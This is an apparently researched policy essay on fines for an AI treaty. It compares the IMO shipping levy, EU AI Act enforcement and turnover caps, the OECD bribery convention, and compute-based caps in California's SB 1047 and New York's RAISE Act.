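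The price a ship pays depends on which of two emissions limits it exceeds. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the prices for 2028 to 2030 are $100 a tonne for emissions above the stricter limit and $380 a tonne for those that also exceed the looser one. A ship with 1,000 tonnes in the $100 band, 500 tonnes in the $380 band and no credits would pay $100,000 plus $190,000, or $290,000.

Nobody would have to prove fault or choose an amount, which makes the system cheap to run and hard to manipulate in a company's favour. King & Spalding call the payments penalties, but the IMO calls them compliance fees, and a ship that pays remains within the rules. Letting ships pay to comply is reasonable for emissions, where one more tonne from one ship does little harm, but under a ban on large training runs it would amount to selling permission. An AI agency could still use a fixed tariff for late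 declarations.

States, rather than the IMO, would enforce the charge. A ship's flag state, the country where its owner has registered it, would have to make the ship comply, and port states could inspect foreign ships that docked. Port inspections matter because many owners register their ships in countries with light regulation. Dutch inspectors could still check such a ship when it unloaded in Rotterdam. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a port state is a country where the developer sells its models or buys its chips.

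IMO members approved the draft framework in April 2025, but adopting it has proved difficult. Adoption required two-thirds of the votes cast by members of the underlying treaty. In October, a motion to postpone adoption for a year passed by 57 votes to 49. The United States had threatened supporters of the charge with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

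In December 2026 the members postponed the decision again. According to Shah's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars". The members did approve a weaker text as a basis for further talks in April. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an option that would let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying the fund. Because these investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. The rules would now take effect in 2029 at the earliest. The original version technically remains available, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026), but its chances look poor.

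Several delegations also dispute the framework's legal basis, arguing that the treaty annex it would amend does not allow mandatory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid that dispute by writing the power to charge companies into the original treaty. They would find it harder to avoid political opposition. If the United States was willing to threaten its trading partners over shipping fuel, it would probably do at least as much to protect its AI companies from a fine it opposed.

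### How the European Commission can fine an AI developer

The European Commission already has the powers that an international AI agency would need, but only over developers that offer models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require corrections and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and took effect eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

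If the Commission suspects that a developer has released a model without assessing its most serious risks, the Commission's AI Office, which handles these cases, can begin with an informal dialogue or a request for documents. The Commission can also fine the developer for giving a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model. Its decision must specify the kind of access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. PPC Land (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft's use of employee access as the standard, because the amount of access would vary from one company to another.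 The group also wanted a way to contest the terms before complying. The final regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation, but it keeps the employee standard and adds no special procedure for objections.

The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to test AI models. In the Microsoft case, by contrast, the Commission lost its monitoring trustee because no law allowed it to appoint one. Under the Act, the Commission has to check the experts' ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous twelve months, and the developer can raise concerns about their independence.

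The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model without first imposing a fine. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, even before it opens formal proceedings.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can see a fuller file under confidentiality rules. The Commission then has no fixed deadline for its decision.

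The same institution therefore investigates the developer, accuses it and sets the fine. The main safeguard is the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Once a fine is final, the money goes into the EU budget.

The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. An AI treaty would need a different rule for secret training runs, since a developer could otherwise avoid a fine by hiding a run for five years. The period could begin when inspectors discover the run.

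The Commission probably cannot impose daily fines on these developers. Its power to penalise them comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which provides for fines but does not mention periodic penalties. The implementing regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" only in its rules on time limits, and a procedural regulation cannot create a penalty that the act leaves out. By contrast, the EU's laws on large online platforms expressly allow daily penalties.

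A developer that refuses access to its model therefore faces a single fine. The Commission could make a new request and fine a second refusal, or require the developer to withdraw the model. The developer would lose sales every day the model was withdrawn, so the power to require withdrawal could replace much of the pressure of a repeating fine. It would have little effect on a developer with few European customers.

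No fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026, but an investigation can take years. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

Staffing may slow the first cases. In July, the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four of those months have passed, which is too short a time to call the system weak, particularly since the Commission took far longer in the Microsoft case.

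The AI Act also covers much less than a treaty on frontier AI would. Its duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market, and it sets no limit on training. The Commission probably could not fine a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and kept it for internal use.

### One standard, many national penalties

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, drew up the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. Countries that join the convention must make bribing foreign officials a crime and punish it with "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties. Each country chooses its own amounts, prosecutes in its own courts and keeps the money.

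Countries have written very different laws to meet the same three adjectives. Until 2020, Swedish courts could fine a company at most 10 million kronor, or roughly $1 million, though they could also confiscate its profits. American courts could fine a company twice what it had gained from the bribe. A company could easily find the Swedish fine worth paying to win a billion-dollar contract.

The convention's members review each other. Officials from two countries lead the examination of a third, studying its laws and interviewing its prosecutors. The country under review can comment on the report but cannot block it, and the OECD publishes the findings. These reviews have improved national laws. Sweden, for example, raised its maximum fine to 500 million kronor after years of criticism. But the reviewers cannot prosecute anyone, and two decades after the convention took effect, nearly half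 of its members had never punished a person or company for foreign bribery.

Article 5 of the convention also forbids members to let their economic interests, their relations with other states or a company's identity influence a prosecution. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office nevertheless dropped an investigation into BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, over its arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government had threatened to end its cooperation against terrorism. Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008 because the prosecutor had acted to protect public safety, a reason that Article 5 does not mention.

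American prosecutors also pursued BAE. In 2010 the company pleaded guilty to offences that included false statements about its anti-bribery controls, and paid $400 million. In Britain it paid £30 million over its accounts for a radar sale to Tanzania. The two cases covered different conduct, so the amounts are not directly comparable, but the American case shows that a second country can penalise a company when its home state stops pursuing a case against it.

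Such pressure can also change how the home state behaves. France reformed its bribery law in 2016 after critical peer reviews and large American fines on French companies. In 2020 the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States. France imposed the largest share, €2.1 billion, although the French state owned about 11 percent of the company.

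The arrangement is weaker when the leading enforcer cuts back. In February 2025 President Trump paused American enforcement of the law on foreign bribery, arguing that it put US companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed cases four months later with narrower priorities. A government that sees AI as a race could make the same argument for its own developers and could cite national security even more readily than Britain did.

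### What a treaty minimum would have to specify

A treaty that required only "dissuasive" fines for AI developers would probably produce the same spread. The AI Act uses the same term, but it also sets figures and assigns one authority to apply them.

A treaty can set a minimum for the highest fine that national law allows, or for the fine that a regulator actually imposes. A 2024 EU directive on environmental crime takes the first approach. For the worst corporate offences, each member state must allow a maximum fine of at least 5 percent of turnover or €40 million. Courts can then impose a serious fine, but they don't have to. If the hypothetical developer's home state allowed fines of up to $10 billion but fined it $50 million for its forbidden run, the state would have met this kind of treaty minimum, and the developer would still be $2.95 billion better off.

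For breaches of the central limit, the treaty should therefore set a minimum for the fine actually imposed. It could require the regulator to charge at least its estimate of the developer's gain, plus a margin for error and for the chance that a breach goes undetected. A regulator that charged less would have to publish its reasons. National regulators could keep more freedom over small breaches, where uniformity matters less.

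The treaty would also have to settle questions that lawyers could otherwise use to reduce the fine. It should state whether a parent company pays its subsidiary's fines, whether carelessness is enough for liability, and whether each model counts as a separate violation. If it requires daily fines, it needs a common starting date, because a regulator could otherwise shorten the period by delaying its notice.

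Deadlines matter just as much. A home state might have 30 days to open a case after the treaty's agency reports a suspected breach, and a year to decide it. National courts would also need to accept the agency's inspection records as evidence, or a developer could dispute the facts again in a friendlier court.

If the home state missed a deadline or charged too little, the treaty could let another Party collect the difference. If the minimum fine were $6 billion and the home state charged only $50 million, a country where the developer did business could charge the remaining $5.95 billion. The agency would have to choose that country, or several might each charge the difference. Letting another Party collect would also give the home state a reason to impose the full fine itself, because the developer would pay $6 billion either way and a lenient home state would lose most of the money to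 another country.

### When the government is on the developer's side

A developer's home regulator can handle ordinary breaches, but it is the worst choice when the government regards the developer as a national asset. Governments do sometimes fine such companies heavily, as France did with Airbus, but France acted alongside two foreign prosecutors and after years of outside pressure.

An international body avoids that conflict of interest only if the home state can't control its decisions. Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would begin as the agency's only two council members, so each would have to agree to fines on its own companies. A panel of independent judges would be better placed to decide. The agency would still need the home state's permission to enter a data centre and its help to collect fines.

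The authorities in a large market can fine a foreign developer without its home government's consent, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. They would face strong foreign resistance, and they could threaten only what the developer earns or owns in that market. Such fines are therefore a good second line of enforcement against a company with customers around the world, but are weak against one that sells mainly at home.

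The most practical combination would have the agency establish the facts, give the home state the first chance to fine, and let other Parties collect any shortfall. Governments may accept an agency that measures compute more easily than one that can take billions from their companies. The home state would also find a token fine much harder to defend once the agency had published a finding that a developer used three times the permitted compute.

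Fines don't work well if the developer is part of the state, since a home regulator would be fining its own government. An international body could at least require the fine to be paid outside the country. The Seabed Authority has signed exploration contracts with governments, including those of India and South Korea, and Article 18 doesn't exempt them from fines.

Some existing laws and treaties make exceptions for military and security matters. The Law of the Sea convention lets states withhold information if disclosure would harm their essential security interests, and lets them opt out of binding procedures for disputes over military activities. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence, and the treaty behind the shipping charge exempts warships. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would probably ask for similar exceptions, which would exclude some of the most dangerous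 training runs.

To cover military training runs, an agreement would have to name military laboratories explicitly and treat a breach by one as a breach by the state. The case would then go to the treaty's court or council without passing through a national regulator. A private developer working under a defence contract should still be liable for its own fine. Otherwise a government could protect a favoured company by giving its forbidden training run a military purpose.

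## What does a cap limit, and what if it is tied to revenue?

The treaty will probably limit how much any authority can fine a developer. The EU's AI Act already sets such a limit. Under its rules for general-purpose models, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most $0.6 billion, far too little to deter its forbidden training run. A cap weakens deterrence, but lawmakers have good reasons for wanting one.

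### Why agreements cap fines

A cap keeps the penalty in proportion to the offence. Without one, a daily fine for a missing form could eventually exceed the fine for a forbidden training run, and few courts would uphold it. A cap also makes the largest possible fine predictable. A company that sells shares has to describe its legal risks to investors, and with a cap it can tell them the most it could be fined.

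Governments are more willing to join an agreement if they can tell their parliaments what it could cost. Developers are also more willing to join if they know what it could cost them, because the fear of a wrongful fine can keep honest ones out. In the membership model, where workable fines ran from €1.02 billion to €4.67 billion, a cap of €4 billion would reassure them and still allow a fine large enough to deter cheats.

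Authorities sometimes impose large fines wrongly. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) puts the European Commission's antitrust fines between May 2004 and August 2024 at more than €42 billion, of which the courts upheld about €37 billion. Some of the other €5 billion may still have been under appeal, but the gap is wide for an authority with decades of practice, and a new AI agency would probably do worse. A cap limits the damage to an honest company that is wrongly fined, though it cannot prevent the mistake.

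### What a cap costs in deterrence

If the invented developer has an even chance of being caught, a fine capped at $0.6 billion can deter it only from breaches worth less than $0.3 billion. Skipping a test to launch its model a month early would earn it about $0.16 billion, so a fine within the cap could deter that breach, but not the forbidden run.

Once a breach is bad enough to attract the maximum fine, making it worse does not increase the fine. If a developer would already pay $0.6 billion for exceeding a compute limit by a tenth, the fine gives it no reason not to exceed the limit tenfold. Lower ceilings for lesser breaches reduce this problem. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows that Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers most companies other than developers of general-purpose models, sets three ceilings: 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, 3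 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for giving authorities misleading information.

Those levels also create a temptation to lie, because a company that risks 7 percent for a prohibited use risks only another 1 percent by lying about it. The rules for general-purpose models avoid this by using a single limit. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3 percent or €15 million for breaking the rules, giving false information or refusing access to a model, so a developer can't lower the limit by choosing one offence over another. The article covers careless breaches as well as deliberate ones. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once but does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose one.

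### Fixed sums and shares of turnover

The simplest cap is a fixed sum. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to an analysis by the research firm Omdia, reported in Cyprus Mail. The law took effect in January 2026, but regulators promised a grace period of at least a year before issuing fines. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

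The invented developer earns Korea's maximum fine of $20,000 in about half a minute, California's $1 million in 26 minutes, and the EU's $0.6 billion in 11 days. California's limit applies to each violation, so the total can grow, but it would take 6,000 violations to reach the $6 billion that would deter the forbidden run. The Korean and California laws were not written to deter such a run. A $1 million fine is a reasonable response to a late report, and even the Korean fine might embarrass a company that cares about its reputation.

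A cap set as a share of turnover grows with the company, but it is zero for a company with no turnover. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by setting the cap at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, "whichever is higher". The €15 million figure applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, and the percentage applies above that.

Article 99 reverses the rule for small and medium-sized companies, whose maximum fine is the percentage or the fixed amount, "whichever thereof is lower", according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Lawmakers wanted to protect start-ups, most of which would close if fined €15 million. The EU has since added a separate rule for somewhat larger companies ("small mid-caps"). Article 101 has no lower cap for smaller companies.

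The table compares the four rules, using 3 percent and €15 million (about $17.6 million at $1.17 to the euro). Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Annual revenue | Fixed sum | 3% of turnover | Whichever is higher | Whichever is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| $100 million | 17.6 | 3 | 17.6 | 3 |
| $20 billion | 17.6 | 600 | 600 | 17.6 |
| $400 billion | 17.6 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 17.6 |

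Read literally, the "lower" rule means that nobody could fine a start-up with no revenue. That might be tolerable for a small company that makes dental software. But an AI agreement should not extend the relief to developers above its compute limit, because a laboratory that can pay for a frontier training run is not small in any sense that matters to the treaty, even if it has fifty employees and no customers.

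### The 3 percent cap for real companies

Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory, raised $1 billion within months of its founding in 2024, without a product. The maximum fine under the AI Act for a company in that position would be €15 million, less than 2 percent of the money raised. The percentage rule would have no effect while the company had no revenue.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published its accounts in its *Form S-1* (26 October 2026), which American law requires because the company is selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the main figures. Revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, the latest full year, so the 3 percent cap comes to $138 million. At the end of June 2026 the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 950 times the maximum fine, so a fine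 of that size would not threaten its survival.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of a little over $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. Its cap would be about $12 billion, nearly 90 times Anthropic's. If each company could gain $3 billion from a forbidden run and had an even chance of being caught, the EU could deter Alphabet with a fine of just over $6 billion. Anthropic's cap would be far too low to deter it, although the two companies' models might be equally dangerous.

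Basing the cap on profit would be worse, because accounting charges can distort profit much more easily than revenue. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which would make a profit-based cap zero. About $94.3 billion of that loss was an accounting charge recorded because the company had become more valuable.

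### When last year's revenue is out of date

The AI Act bases its revenue-linked cap on turnover from "the preceding financial year". That works well for a cement company, whose revenue changes little from year to year. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold each year, so its cap would be based on about a tenth of its current revenue.

The table applies the 3 percent rule to each year. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models before August 2026, so the first two rows are hypothetical. The last row assumes that Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 equals its third-quarter revenue, which *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts at $17 billion.

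| Year of the fine | Revenue in the year before | 3% of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $41 million | $1.2 million |
| 2025 | $386 million | $11.6 million |
| 2026 | $4.585 billion | $138 million |
| 2027 | about $50 billion | about $1.5 billion |

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's cap would have been €15 million instead of a percentage of its revenue. In 2026 the cap was $138 million, which Anthropic earned in about 18 hours at its third-quarter pace.

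A decision on 31 December 2026 could therefore cost Anthropic at most $138 million, while one made a day later could cost up to eleven times as much. A fast-growing developer would want to settle before the new year, and an authority would be tempted to wait. These incentives reverse when revenue is falling, and a developer could lower its cap by selling its main business before the decision.

The AI Act leaves some doubt about which year's revenue sets the cap, because "preceding" could mean the year before the breach or the year before the decision. EU competition law uses the business year before the decision, according to the European Commission's page on fines. If an AI treaty used the year before the breach, a developer that broke the rules while small would face only a small cap for that breach, however much it later earned from it.

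A treaty could base the cap on the highest of three figures: the developer's revenue in the year of the breach, in the year before the decision, and in the latest four quarters. Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 comes to roughly $35 billion, with the last quarter of 2025 estimated from published growth rates. That would give a cap of about $1.05 billion. Auditors normally check annual accounts but not quarterly ones, and many developers publish neither, so the treaty would have to require developers to send the agency their quarterly revenue, with a penalty for false figures.

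Even an up-to-date turnover figure measures only what the company earns now, while the company may break the rule for what a new model will earn later. For the central limit on training, the cap could instead be 3 percent of turnover or three times the gain from the breach, whichever is higher. The maximum for the invented developer would then rise from $0.6 billion to $9 billion, which is more than the $6 billion needed. The authority would have to estimate the gain, and the developer would dispute the estimate, but a cap based on turnover alone avoids that dispute only because it ignores the gain.

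### How close do fines come to the limit?

The longest record of a turnover cap in use comes from the EU's fines for cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The cap is 10 percent of worldwide turnover, higher than in the AI Act. According to the Commission's cartel statistics, roughly half of the companies fined since 2006 have paid less than 1 percent of their turnover, and around one in ten has paid between 9 and 10 percent.

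The figures are low partly because the Commission reduces fines for companies that confess and provide evidence, sometimes to zero. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) explains that the Commission also starts its calculation from a different number, up to 30 percent of the company's annual sales of the affected product in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), multiplied by the number of years in the cartel. It applies the 10 percent limit afterwards, so the limit matters only if the result is higher.

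Suppose an AI authority used the same method with a rate of 20 percent, and the invented developer and a technology group each sold $4 billion of an unlawful model in Europe every year for three years. The calculation gives a fine of $2.4 billion for both. A cap of 10 percent of total revenue would reduce the fine to $2 billion for the developer, which has revenue of $20 billion. The group, with revenue of $400 billion, would pay the full $2.4 billion, or 0.6 percent of its revenue. Under the AI Act's 3 percent cap, the developer would pay $0.6 billion and the group would still pay $2.4 billion, four times as much for the same conduct.

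Companies that sell one product reach a turnover cap sooner than conglomerates do. Several leading AI laboratories sell little apart from access to their models, so the cap would limit their fines most often. Fines on large groups have tended to stay far below it. The Commission's 2018 fine on Google over its Android phone software was €4.34 billion, a record at the time, but it came to between 4 and 5 percent of Alphabet's revenue for the previous year.

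A developer deciding whether to break a rule will consider the usual fine rather than the maximum. If authorities typically charged the invented developer 1 percent of its turnover and had an even chance of catching it, breaking the rule would cost it $0.1 billion on average. Raising the cap from 3 to 10 percent would not change that figure unless authorities also charged more. A treaty therefore needs a method for calculating the fine as well as a cap.

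### Whose revenue counts?

A company's turnover can vary greatly depending on how the treaty defines turnover. Lawyers will argue over the definition whenever it changes the cap by billions, so the treaty should settle the definition in advance.

A cap based on a frontier laboratory's own revenue could be tiny if the laboratory belongs to a much larger group. Google DeepMind, for example, sells little under its own name, and the hedge fund High-Flyer founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and paid for its early work. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* reads the Act's limit for general-purpose models as 3 percent of worldwide group turnover. Lawmakers probably intended that, but the text is ambiguous. Article 101, which sets this limit, refers only to the "provider", whereas Article 99 refers to an "undertaking", which in EU competition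 law means the whole business under common control.

It can also be hard to tell who controls a company. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single share with no right to profits. A separate trust, also with no financial stake, will elect most of the board. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. No one would count as Anthropic's owner under a rule based on majority ownership. This matters little for Anthropic, whose revenue appears in its own accounts, but a group could copy the structure to keep its revenue out of the calculation. The treaty could count the revenue of every company that has the power to approve or stop the training run.

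Total worldwide revenue is a simpler measure than revenue from AI alone, and auditors have already checked it. Google, for example, puts AI into its search engine and earns money from the advertisements beside the answers. Its accountants would have a great deal of freedom in deciding how much of that is AI revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would object to paying a fine scaled to its advertising business, and the objection has some force when the breach is a late report. If the result is too harsh for minor breaches, a lower percentage would be a simpler fix than a narrower definition of revenue.

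A revenue-based cap also depends on how a company counts sales made through partners. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic appears to count the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a cost. The Hindustan Times reports that these fees and similar payments rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If Anthropic counted only what it received, its revenue for the half-year would be at least $2.7 billion lower, and a cap of 3 percent of that revenue would be at least $81 million lower, without any change in the business.

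A developer could go further and license its model to a partner for a nominal fee, and the partner could then sell access and record the revenue as its own. About $7.8 billion of Anthropic's half-year revenue passed through partners and could be left out of the calculation this way. To prevent that, the treaty could count everything customers pay for access to the developer's models, whoever bills them.

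A government laboratory has no turnover, so only a fixed amount can limit its fine. A fine of €15 million would probably be too small to deter a defence ministry. The treaty could base the cap on the laboratory's budget, but military budgets are often secret, and a government could divide the project among several ministries. It would be more reliable to fine the state using a formula based on its GDP, as the EU does with its members.

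Inflation reduces the value of a fixed cap every year. At 2 percent inflation, €15 million would buy 18 percent less after a decade. Exchange rates can also change the value of a cap set in euros for a company that earns dollars. The Montreal Convention, which sets airlines' liability for accidents, addresses both problems. Its limits are in special drawing rights, a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on the dollar, euro, yuan, yen and pound, and a review every five years adjusts the limits for inflation. An AI agreement between the United States and China could do the same, and neither side would then have to accept the other's currency.

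### Research spending as an alternative

A laboratory with no customers still pays for chips, electricity and researchers, so its spending on research and development (R&D) may be a better measure of its size than revenue. If a laboratory with no revenue spent $2 billion a year on R&D, a cap of 30 percent of that spending would allow a fine of up to $600 million, compared with €15 million under the AI Act.

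Research spending also seems to grow more steadily than revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. This spending grew fivefold while revenue grew fourteenfold, so a cap based on the previous year's spending would also have been out of date, but by much less than one based on revenue.

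The figure is an estimate because Anthropic runs its computers as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between research and serving customers. A developer could lower its reported research spending by assigning more of the pool to customers. Research also includes safety work, which the cap should not discourage. If the treaty counted safety research, a developer that did more of it would face a higher cap. If the treaty left it out, developers would have a reason to label ordinary research "safety". Counting it is the smaller problem, because a higher cap costs a company nothing unless it breaks the rules.

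American proposals already use research spending, but to decide which developers a law covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would place its heaviest duties on "very large" developers. According to the newsletter Amuse on X, a developer would be in that group if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months, counting its affiliates. Anthropic published its own framework for regulation earlier that year. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

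None of these figures limits a fine. A developer that spends $11 billion over three years and one that spends $100 billion would both be "very large", so the threshold alone would not make the second pay more. To base a cap on research spending, lawmakers would have to set it as a percentage of that spending.

The thresholds still offer two lessons for drafting a cap. The FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would escape the top group. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it would include that laboratory. A cap could likewise be the higher of 3 percent of revenue and a larger percentage of research spending. The second lesson is that three years of spending are harder to manipulate than one, because a developer cannot easily change accounts it closed two years ago. Most of this spending pays for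 compute, and a cap could also be based directly on compute.

### Several fines for one breach

The EU's 10 percent limit in competition law applies to each infringement, so a company that joins two cartels can pay up to 10 percent for each. An aggregate cap limits the total instead. If the invented developer faced at most 3 percent per breach and 5 percent for all breaches in a calendar year, two maximum fines would reach the annual limit of $1 billion. Further breaches that year would add no fine, so a developer planning several violations would commit them all in the same year.

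Counting over any twelve consecutive months would remove the advantage of choosing the calendar year, but the third breach would still bring no further fine. An annual cap therefore makes sense for paperwork violations, because one faulty computer system can produce hundreds of late reports, but it is unwise for breaches of the agreement's central limit. A higher cap for repeat offenders would also help.

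In *Global AI Governance Overview*, a study of more than 40 regulatory documents, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) found that a single AI decision can break several regulations at once, exposing a company to cumulative penalties. A forbidden training run, for example, might lead to fines from the developer's home state, the European Commission and every other country where the company sells the model.

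If ten authorities each charged the invented developer the 3 percent maximum, it would pay $6 billion, about the sum needed to deter the run. Several low caps can therefore add up to an adequate one. But the total would depend on how many countries chose to act, and a developer with few foreign customers might pay only once. An honest developer would also risk being wrongly fined by any of the ten authorities. A treaty would do better to set one total that is large enough and divide it among the countries.

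If a single cap covers fines from all authorities, there must be a rule on who collects. If the first to act keeps the money, countries will race to issue fines, and the company's home state will usually collect first because it has access to the company's evidence and bank accounts. A government friendly to the company could use up most of the cap and leave little for other countries.

To avoid double payment in foreign bribery cases, prosecutors in each country work out their own penalty and subtract some or all of what the company is paying elsewhere for the same conduct. In the Airbus settlement of 2020, American prosecutors set a penalty of about $2.1 billion for bribery and credited about $1.8 billion that Airbus had agreed to pay in France, so the company owed the United States about $0.3 billion for those charges.

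With full crediting, the company pays only the largest single penalty. If the invented developer's home state fined it $0.4 billion, the European Commission $0.6 billion and a third authority $0.5 billion, it would pay $0.6 billion in total instead of the usual $1.5 billion. A low fine from a lenient home state therefore cannot protect the developer from a higher fine elsewhere.

Countries can also agree on how to divide a penalty. When the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht settled bribery charges in 2016, prosecutors considered a penalty of $4.5 billion appropriate, but the company said it could pay only $2.6 billion. Brazil was to receive 80 percent of the penalty, and the United States and Switzerland 10 percent each. Without that agreement, the three countries would have competed for too little money.

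Under American policy since 2018, prosecutors in bribery cases should consider penalties a company has paid elsewhere, but any reduction is at their discretion. Article 99 of the AI Act similarly requires national authorities to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same infringement. Article 101, which covers fines imposed by the Commission, does not list that factor, although the Commission's duty to set proportionate fines might lead to the same result.

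An AI treaty should make crediting compulsory, since a developer might face a dozen authorities that are not used to working together. It should give credit only for money the developer has paid and not received back. If the home state fined the developer $0.4 billion and gave it a new $0.3 billion subsidy a month later, the other authorities should deduct only $0.1 billion.

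## Could a cap be tied to computing power instead?

A cap based on revenue would keep fines very small for a laboratory with no customers, however large its training runs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have based the cap on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so no court ever applied the formula. He objected to the bill's scope, not to how it calculated fines, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

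### California's formula

Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the state's attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. That cost would have been based on average market prices for cloud computing (renting chips in someone else's data centre) at the time of training.

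The formula applied only to violations that killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its yearly audit and harmed nobody would not have faced this fine, though a court could still have ordered it to comply. Cloud companies had a separate duty to check on customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. The fines for failing to do so had fixed limits of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations.

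The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, so the cap for a first violation was at least $10 million for a model trained from scratch. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost above $10 million, but it was unclear whether the cost of the original training counted toward the cap for these models. For a company that spent $12 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $1 billion to train, the 10 percent cap would be $1.2 million if only the fine-tuning counted, or $101.2 million if the original training counted too.

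### Why New York dropped a similar formula

New York's RAISE Act also began with a cap tied to compute cost. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) describes the original bill as inspired by SB 1047. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) capped penalties at 5 percent of compute cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. These percentages were half of California's, but they applied to the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models. The penalties also covered any breach of the developer's safety and reporting duties, so the attorney general could have sought them for a late incident report that did no harm.

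If the hypothetical developer had spent $4 billion training frontier models over the years, its cap would have been $200 million for a first violation and $600 million for a later one.

The weak point was that the developer supplied the figure. The bill required each large developer to report its total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and the cap was a percentage of the cost "as reported by the large developer". A developer that reported $1 billion instead of $4 billion would have cut its cap from $200 million to $50 million. The lower cap would also have applied to the fine for the false report. A treaty could avoid this by using the inspectors' figure whenever it is higher than the developer's.

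In a later version of the bill, the New York State Senate replaced the percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The old formula would have set the same limits for a developer that had spent $200 million on compute, so the change lowered the limits for any developer that had spent more. The invented developer's cap for a first violation would have fallen from $200 million to $10 million.

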